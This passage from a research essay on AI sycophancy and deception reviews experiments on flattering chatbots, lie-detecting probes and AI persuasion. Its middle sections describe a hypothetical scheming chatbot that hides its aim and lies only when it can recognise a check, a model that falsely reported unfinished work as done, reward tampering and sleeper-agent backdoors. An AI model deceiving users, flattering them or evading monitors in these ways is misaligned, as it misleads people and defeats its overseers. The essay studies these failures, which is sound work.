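Trial users liked the model, but the public soon complained about it. Users may have enjoyed its compliments at first, then valued them less once they noticed that it praised every idea. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Another possibility is that average approval rose in the trial even though a minority strongly objected. A few alarming screenshots can then damage a model's reputation even if thousands of users are mildly pleased.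 Without the trial's figures, there is no way to choose between these explanations.

### What OpenAI promised, and sycophancy since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block its release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This last promise addresses the supposed cause most directly, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check because OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

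Later models have remained sycophantic, though more mildly than the withdrawn update, and the problem does not seem to be increasing. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model, on average, raised more considerations in favour of the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

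Sycophancy about personal conduct is also common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

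### Do people prefer a flattering adviser?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users tend to reward agreement, as the annotators did in Anthropic's comparison data. Two large experiments published in 2026 appear to have conflicting results on whether users do this.

Cheng and colleagues ran three studies with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either took their side, about as often as leading commercial models do, or disapproved of their conduct.

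Participants whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The differences were larger for imagined quarrels. Participants also rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher across the three studies, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to return to the flattering chatbot with similar problems.

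The flattery was also hard for people to recognise. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". Those who were told a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told the same reply came from a person, but it influenced both groups just as much. Users noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery because it was too obvious. They might not have complained about a model that flattered them at the ordinary rate.

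Conlon and Schwardmann examined mostly economic decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or what tax someone owes. About 1,500 people made ten decisions each, out of a set of 30. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once, chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or chatted with one that had an extra instruction to make them feel confident about their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

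The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77%. But people did not prefer the more sycophantic version. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later conversation, though that difference could be chance. The choice of model made a larger difference. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o for usefulness, and people were more than five percentage points more likely to choose it again.

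The ordinary chatbot also moved people away from their initial leanings on average. Take people deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Some lean towards giving a lot and others towards giving little, and a chatbot that only encouraged them would drive the two groups further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this for every decision, in units of the standard deviation, the typical spread of choices among people who had no chat. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning towards the higher option by 0.113 units and raised those of people leaning towards the lower one by 0.103. The change in the distance between them was therefore

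$$-0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216$$

Without a chat, the two groups were 1.03 units apart, so the chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The more flattering chatbot left the gap almost unchanged. Few of the 249 researchers who predicted the result expected this pattern, and 82% thought that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart.

The most likely explanation is that even a sycophantic chatbot mentions things people have overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, errors were 0.12 units smaller after a chat with the ordinary version. Matters of taste or morality have no correct answer to check against, so Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people became more confident in their choices, which is poor evidence that the choices were better. The more flattering chatbot raised confidence more than the ordinary one but apparently reduced errors less. Someone who gives a thumbs-up because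 she feels sure of her decision would therefore reward the more flattering chatbot.

### Why the two experiments differ

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Quarrels, real or imagined | Mostly economic decisions |
| Flattering chatbot compared with | A disapproving one | One that was already agreeable |
| Group without AI advice | No | Yes |
| Main measure | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | Distance between people with opposite leanings |
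| Preference | For the flattering version | Slightly against the more flattering version |

The two results on preference are compatible, because the experiments compared different amounts of flattery. People may prefer agreement to disapproval and still see no benefit in a chatbot that agrees more than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already found roughly the level that users like best. If so, training on ratings would push a disapproving model towards agreement, but only up to about that level. This is hard to reconcile with the April update, which flattered users more than the public would accept and still did well in its trial. However, trial users may have liked other changes in the update.

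The choice of comparison affects the results on harm too. In the live chats about real quarrels, people rated how much they were in the right at about 5.2 out of 7 after flattery and 4.2 after disapproval. Flattery could have raised their ratings, disapproval could have lowered them, or both. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it had no neutral chatbot and no group without advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing neutral condition, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

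The topic probably matters too. Few people's self-respect depends on their estimate of a stranger's tax bill, and a chatbot can give them useful facts about it. In a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot has only the user's account, and an honest reply may require her to accept blame. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested moral decisions and found no sign that chatting polarized people on those either. But those decisions were about dividing a few dollars with an anonymous stranger, where little is at stake morally, and the researchers accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or pride is involved.

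A third study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), helps to separate the effect of the topic from that of the comparison chatbot, because it used personal topics and included a neutral chatbot. For three weeks, 1,364 people were given either no chatbot or a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one to talk to about matters such as relationships and habits. People normally preferred to take such questions to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, mostly because people felt understood. The effect is small, but it suggests that on personal matters flattery attracts people even when the alternative is neutral rather than critical.

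### How users rated troubling conversations with Claude

In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues had access to users' thumbs ratings, which record what people did rather than what they say they would do in an experiment. They used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort users' beliefs, take over their moral judgements, or make personal decisions for them. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards.

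Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Milder cases were much more common on personal subjects, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. The risk to users' beliefs came mainly from sycophancy, and Claude seldom invented facts outright. In a typical severe case, a user suspected that people were watching her and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED", and she built a larger theory on the answer.

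The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, collected between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave risky conversations above-average approval for all three kinds of risk, whatever the subject. This supports but doesn't prove the idea that users reward harmful agreement, because the researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a more honest reply, and people who come for reassurance may be easier to please.

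The share of rated conversations with such risks also rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or a larger share of the people leaving ratings may have had fewer technical complaints.

The severe cases are too rare to show up in average approval, as were the few gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations. If an update doubled the number of conversations with a severe risk of distorted beliefs, and each extra conversation changed from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, approval would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points.

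Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would discourage disempowering replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such replies, 32 times each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the rest. However, the test covered more than flattery, because it counted any direct verdict on a user's moral question as disempowering, and it used Anthropic's reward model, not OpenAI's.

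Still, the result raises a doubt about OpenAI's explanation, which depends on a primary reward signal that counteracted sycophancy until other signals diluted it. If the primary signal, like this reward model, favoured neither honest nor flattering replies, it had no such effect to dilute. In the example of the woman who wants to open a shop, it would score the two replies equally instead of scoring the honest one 0.3 higher, and the flattering reply would have the higher total as soon as the thumbs ratings had any weight.

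## How misleading that was rewarded differs from deliberate deception

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is that users rewarded flattery, so training produced more of it. This could happen without the model having a plan. But a model could also give people false beliefs to protect or advance an aim of its own, and a single reply may not show which has happened.

Suppose a homeowner asks two chatbots whether her kitchen wall is load-bearing, and both wrongly tell her, in the same words, that it isn't. The *approval-trained chatbot* learned from thumbs-up ratings that people like to hear they can go ahead with their plans. The *scheming chatbot* has somehow acquired the aim of winning work for one building firm, which it pursues in every conversation and hides from its developers.

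### Definitions with and without intent

Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in 2023 that requires intent. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T falsely believes the statement, and
- S does not believe it.

The definition refers only to behaviour. S *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the statement to be false. S *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test for intention is whether S would be content to switch policies if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

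In one of their examples, a player who is either strong or weak must defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only weak players. The player gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for making the move that suits its strength, which for a weak player is retreating. Since most players are strong, the opponent attacks only those who retreat. A weak player therefore scores 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. If it were sure to escape attack either way, it would score 3 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would retreat. The weak player therefore defends in order to prevent an attack, which it does by making the opponent believe it is strong.

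In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception without requiring intent, as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Whether AI systems have beliefs or goals is controversial, and Park and colleagues think regulators and researchers shouldn't have to settle this before dealing with a system that regularly misleads people. Their definition covers sycophancy and would also cover the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also defines deception without intent, and concedes that this is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word.

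The definitions agree on clear cases. Park and colleagues describe one involving Cicero, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection against any invasion there.

Both chatbots deceive the homeowner by Park and colleagues' definition. The scheming chatbot also deceives by Ward's definition, because it would have no reason to lie if the firm were sure to get the work. The approval-trained chatbot is harder to classify by Ward's definition. If it is still in training, guaranteeing approval whatever it said would remove the pressure towards the false answer, so the chatbot and its training together pass the test for intent. A finished chatbot that repeats a fixed habit would fail the test, because it would give the same answer even if approval were guaranteed. The narrower term used here, *deliberate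 deception*, covers only the scheming chatbot.

### What the model knows and what its scores show

| | Approval-trained chatbot | Scheming chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does it represent the truth? | Sometimes | It at least does not believe what it says |
| Does its behaviour depend on being watched? | Only if training rewarded different answers in different situations | Yes, if it can recognise a check |
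| Does the fault show in training scores? | Yes, when someone compares approval with accuracy | Perhaps not at all |
| What would cure it? | Ratings based on better information | Removing the aim |

A model can know the right answer and still give the one that people like. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that models rejected plainly wrong sums when the user gave no opinion, but accepted them when the user agreed with them. Later studies of models' internal activity, summarised in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), found that models represent sycophancy and truthfulness independently. A model that misleads people despite knowing the truth is therefore not necessarily scheming.

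A model may also say what people like without regard to whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, and *Machine Bullshit* proposes an index for it. The researchers estimate a model's belief *p* that a statement is true from its answer to a multiple-choice question. They then record whether it claims the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0), and calculate

$$\text{index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

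where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An honest model has a correlation near 1, and a model that always says the opposite of what it believes has one near −1, so both have an index near 0. The index approaches 1 when claims have nothing to do with beliefs. The shopping assistant trained on customers' immediate ratings had moved in this direction.

However, the index can't distinguish indifference to the truth from deliberate deception. If the scheming chatbot told almost every homeowner that her wall was safe to remove, its claims would hardly vary with its beliefs, so its index would be close to 1 even if it knew which walls held up the floor above.

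Training scores reveal more, but mainly about the approval-trained chatbot. If developers know the right answers for a sample of walls, they will see its approval rise faster than its accuracy, as Wen and colleagues did with their models. The scheming chatbot could answer that whole sample correctly. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that gives a politician excellent advice for months and then falsely tells him that a trusted adviser is undermining him. The good advice makes him believe the lie, which would barely change the AI's average accuracy. This scenario is speculative, but it shows why a high score is weaker evidence against deception by an AI that can choose when to lie.

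### Giving the evaluator full information

Suppose an engineer now opens up the ceiling before every rating, and the developers keep training both chatbots on the ratings. A false answer about a wall always gets a thumbs-down. Misleading answers no longer improve the approval-trained chatbot's ratings, so further training will remove the habit.

Wen and colleagues came close to testing this when they rewarded models for actual correctness. False approvals then rose much less than under the faulty rewards. In the reading task, models were no longer rewarded for persuasive explanations, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "not sure". In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

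The scheming chatbot would also tell the truth while the engineers were there, because lying would win the firm no work and might expose its aim. Its ratings would be as good as the other chatbot's. But because its answers were already correct, training would have no errors to fix, and its aim could survive. Once the engineers left, it could start lying again.

In practice, nobody can open every ceiling, so developers check only a fraction *q* of the answers. Suppose an unchecked lie is worth 1 to the scheming chatbot, while a lie that developers catch costs it 9, because they will then try to train its aim away. If it can't tell which answers they will check, the expected gain from a lie is

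$$(1 - q) - 9q = 1 - 10q$$

Checking more than one answer in ten is then enough to keep the model honest. If the model can recognise the checks, it will tell the truth in the checked conversations and lie in the others, even if developers check nine answers in ten.

A model can behave worse when unobserved without scheming. If the engineers use technical words and homeowners don't, the approval-trained chatbot can learn to be honest with engineers and reassuring with homeowners. Williams and colleagues' model similarly learned to treat users differently depending on their favourite colour. Accurate ratings in the homeowners' conversations would correct the approval-trained chatbot, but would only give the scheming chatbot more conversations in which it has to behave.

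Training a model to seek the truth might not help with a schemer either. The essay on persuasive AIs argues that if a model is already trying to convince people of something false despite its training, there is no clear reason to expect more training of this kind to stop it. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since some training may well change a model's aims. But developers would need a way to tell whether it had.

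### What a lie detector detects

One way might be to use a *probe*, a small classifier that labels a model's internal activity, for example as honest or deceptive. Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe that had detected intended deception could also detect the misleading programs that their own training had produced.

The deliberate deception came from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. They built the original probe from pairs of short exchanges in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers yes or no. The probe used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two answers to detect flawed programs. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 99.3% of the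 time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wen and colleagues replaced this simple comparison with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. Their probe still detected the sleeper agent well, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

The model may not have known that its programs were wrong, in which case there was no lie to detect. It had learned to write programs that passed simple tests, and could have done so without representing the difference between passing those tests and being correct. Or it may have known, but in a form that the probe missed. Wen and colleagues did not measure what the model believed, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. It does show that a detector's success on a model built to deceive is poor evidence that it will catch misleading behaviour that developers never intended.

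Detectors can also fail on models that researchers have trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. It points out that a model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One reasoned that the user was female, then denied having any information about the user's gender.

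Three detectors used internal activity or the probabilities of the model's answers. When researchers told models to lie, these detectors had a median accuracy of 81% to 85%, counting lies and honest answers equally. On the 13 trained models, their median accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning was right 82% of the time, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies. Such selection is hard to avoid because proving that a model believes something other than what it says already requires a way to detect the lie.

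*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results so far, from more elaborate probes trained on 163,016 conversations. When two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had, a probe distinguished the lie from the truth with an AUROC of 99.5%. The probes were also highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found earlier probes weak.

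However, these probes are designed to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true. Such a probe might flag both chatbots if both knew that the wall was load-bearing, but it would not reveal which one was scheming. It is also not designed to flag either chatbot for saying that many kitchen walls can safely be removed, which is true but equally misleading to the homeowner.

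Some probes also react to falsehoods when nobody is being deceptive. *Position* (2026) found that an earlier set of probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and models reciting a deceptive line as an actor would.

A model that has learned to justify its behaviour may be harder still to detect. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two small models to be hostile to people who asked about losing weight. One gave only the hostile reply, while the other first reasoned that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility would protect the user. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of such questions. A probe for deceptive intent flagged the model that gave no justification at least 96% of the time, but it flagged the model that justified its hostility only about as often as the harmless original model.

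The experiment can't establish Haralambiev's conclusion that the justifying model had come to believe its hostility was helpful, because the two models also differed in whether they reasoned before answering. The result still matters for training on approval, because Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot also justified nearly all its harmful advice as good for the user.

### From pleasing people to deceiving them

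Training that rewards misleading answers might also lead to deliberate deception. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) examined this by training models on a series of tasks where cheating earned a high reward. The early tasks rewarded sycophancy, and later ones rewarded misreporting unfinished work. Some models then tampered with their own reward, though they had never had the chance to do so in training.

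McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the series with GPT-4o-mini and found much less of this. With the standard training method, the model never tampered with its reward, and two of the three runs ended early because cheating had not spread far enough to continue. When the model could see its score during training and reflect on it before trying again, it tampered in two of three runs, but very rarely. Both studies used tasks that a model could score well on only by cheating, so they show what can happen under bad rewards but don't measure how often it does.

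In one of McKee-Reid and colleagues' examples, the model honestly reported that a task was incomplete and got a low score. After reflecting, it planned to deceive the user and then falsely reported that the work was done. This was deliberate, since the model planned to create a false belief, but its goal was still the score. Such a model falls between the two chatbots. A fully informed evaluator would remove its reason to lie about the work, but might give it a reason to interfere with the evaluator's information or the scoring itself.

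Later work also found that cheating for reward can spread to other behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's o3-mini to exploit flawed rewards in coding tasks. During training, it became more deceptive about tools it could not use, while a comparison model became less so. Anthropic also studied broader misalignment arising from such exploitation in 2025 and, according to Haralambiev, found that it was often covert or limited to certain contexts, and that the models might not know they were misaligned. Anthropic considered the context-dependent cases less worrying because the bad behaviour was not coherent. Such a model does more than flatter its evaluators, but it lacks the stable aim that defines the scheming chatbot.

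Sycophancy can also be mistaken for scheming. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that some models misbehave in safety tests because they have picked up that researchers are looking for misbehaviour. Baek and colleagues had an open model read recorded responses written under two conditions, one in which developers might use the conversation for training and one in which it was private. Internal features linked to ratings were 75% more active in the training condition than in the private one, while features linked to getting caught were only 7% more active.

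That is weak evidence for sycophancy, because the model that read the responses had not written them, and a schemer that wanted to avoid retraining would also have reason to think about its ratings. Baek and colleagues conclude that current methods can't distinguish sycophancy from scheming.

This makes it hard to judge attempts to train scheming away, such as the joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025. If a model deceives less in tests after such training, it may no longer aim to deceive, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Developers could tell which with tests that looked exactly like ordinary use, but these are difficult to build. When Baek and colleagues told models that they were talking to real users, the models still judged 15% to 55% of the conversations to be evaluations.

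## AI systems against expert human persuaders

A misleading answer corrupts training only if it convinces the person who rates it, whether or not the model is scheming. That depends partly on how easily people are persuaded. Most persuasion experiments concern political opinions, which often have no correct answer, so they measure something similar to, but not the same as, how easily an evaluator can be convinced of a false answer.

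*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with the strongest human persuaders tested so far. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and several universities, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans the researchers hired.

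### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader arguing for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The last column below shows how much further each group of persuaders moved opinion than the control chat did.

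| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues known a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 |

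The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted people's views by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with the AI.

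Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters. A tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

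The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so a limit on length would not make an AI harmless to an evaluator.

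In the fourth experiment, people received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had already raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The result may not hold for larger sums, because giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision.

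### More claims, and more false ones

An earlier and much larger experiment examined what makes an AI persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They varied the models' size, training and instructions:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
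| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information made these models only slightly more persuasive. They had to persuade everyone and used the information only to adjust their arguments, whereas Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot used it to choose which users to mislead. This difference may explain why personal information mattered more for the chatbot.

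The reward model in this experiment worked much like those in RLHF, except that it predicted changes in belief instead of approval. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

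Most of the successful changes also made the models state more facts. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values were less effective, and some worked worse than giving the model no particular strategy.

The extra claims were less reliable. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower than the 2024 version's. OpenAI doesn't disclose what changed in training between the two versions, so this difference can't be attributed to human feedback. The reward model also reduced accuracy, but only by 2.2 points. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22 claims per conversation,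 and about 30% were inaccurate. Across the whole experiment, it averaged under six claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A better explanation is that pressure to say more made the models less accurate. That would still be a problem for training, because an evaluator impressed by a long list of claims rewards the false ones too.

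The 2026 study suggests that people rarely notice false claims. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to people's sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers likewise reported the fewest errors in the texts that contained the most errors.

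### Right and wrong quiz answers

An evaluator's job is more like answering a quiz than discussing politics. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; cited in other papers as Schoenegger et al.), 888 people answered ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

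Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing them. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, but they could not look anything up.

| Quiz takers' accuracy | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

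Claude was significantly more persuasive than the paid humans in both directions. To see what this means for feedback, count a quiz taker as approving an answer when she picks the one her persuader argued for. With Claude, quiz takers approved 82.4% of right answers and 44.9% of wrong ones, so their discrimination was

$$82.4 - 44.9 = 37.5 \text{ points}$$

People working alone would have agreed with 70.2% of the right answers and 29.8% of the wrong ones if someone had proposed them, a gap of 40.4 points. Claude's arguments therefore raised approval from 50% to about 64% without making people any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap shrank by three points, which is small enough to be chance.

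Claude was wrong half the time by design, but most assistants are right more often. If an assistant were right 90% of the time and people responded to it in the same way, they would answer about 80% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than on their own. This would help quiz takers, but it would be less good for a developer who hopes they will catch the assistant's errors, because they would still accept 45% of them.

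In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, quiz takers answered 75.3% of questions correctly on their own, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the first experiment's human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the two groups of quiz takers took part in separate experiments. In both experiments, accuracy could fall further than it could rise, because people already got about 70% or 75% of the answers right on their own.

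Quiz takers became more wary of Claude as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because people followed its wrong advice less often. Those who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Annotators who read many answers from the same model might learn to distrust it in the same way, but only if they notice at least one of its errors.

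Liu and colleagues attribute part of Claude's advantage to words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely". In the expert study, however, the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for this difference did not reduce the AI systems' lead. The number of claims is the better-supported explanation, although slowing the AI changed several things at once and the other evidence linking claims to persuasion is correlational.

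### What carries over to evaluators

Someone who changes her mind about a housing policy after reading thirty facts, most of them true, may now have a better-founded view than before, so a shift in political opinion can't be counted as an error. Nobody can calculate discrimination from the political experiments because they don't show how often people came to believe something false.

The AI systems also had instructions to persuade, which a chatbot answering an everyday question normally doesn't have. But Wen and colleagues' models learned to argue better for wrong answers without being told to.

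Another difference is that participants had no training in checking claims and little reason to check them, and the quiz rules forbade it. Annotators with a search engine and enough time should do better, but not when a reply makes more claims than they can check. The unrestricted AI in the expert study averaged 37 claims per conversation, and an evaluator who spent two minutes on each would need over an hour. Shorter replies would contain fewer claims to check and would probably be less persuasive, but they could also leave out the evidence that a correct answer is correct. None of these experiments tested which effect is larger.

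In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants from the expert study again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI also had no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is reassuring for politics but not for training, because evaluators usually rate a reply within minutes of reading it, when persuasion is strongest, and their ratings stay in the training data even if they later change their minds.

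### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

Persuasion can also make evaluators more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something else.

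Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, as originally reported, it fell 16.8 points further than in the control group on a scale from 0 to 100, and more than a quarter of the people who had discussed their theory no longer leaned towards believing it. The reduction was just as large two months later. A September 2026 correction to the study's public dataset, *Data from* (2024), lowered the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the 20% figure unchanged.

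The AI achieved this with accurate information. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a press summary of the study. People who hold a false belief can evidently respond to good arguments, even on subjects where psychologists had thought evidence would hardly sway them. An evaluator with a misconception might therefore approve a correct answer if it addressed her reasons for doubting it.

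In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers and others later tested whether AI can spread such beliefs equally well. They had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told an AI to argue for or against it. They allowed the AI to lie in most of the experiments. About 91% of the theories were false.

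With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.9 when the AI argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. A version without safeguards gave similar results. However, very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth, against the theory. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, compared with 7% toward it.

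People also rated the misleading AI more highly in both of these experiments. They considered its arguments stronger (4.11 out of 5 against 3.84 when the version without safeguards was used), said they learned more from it, and found it more collaborative. If they had been annotators, their ratings would have favoured the AI that misled them. However, they had picked theories they found partly credible, so only the honest AI had to disagree with them. The paper is also inconsistent about these ratings, because in an analysis that pools all four experiments, the AI that argued against the theories was rated more highly.

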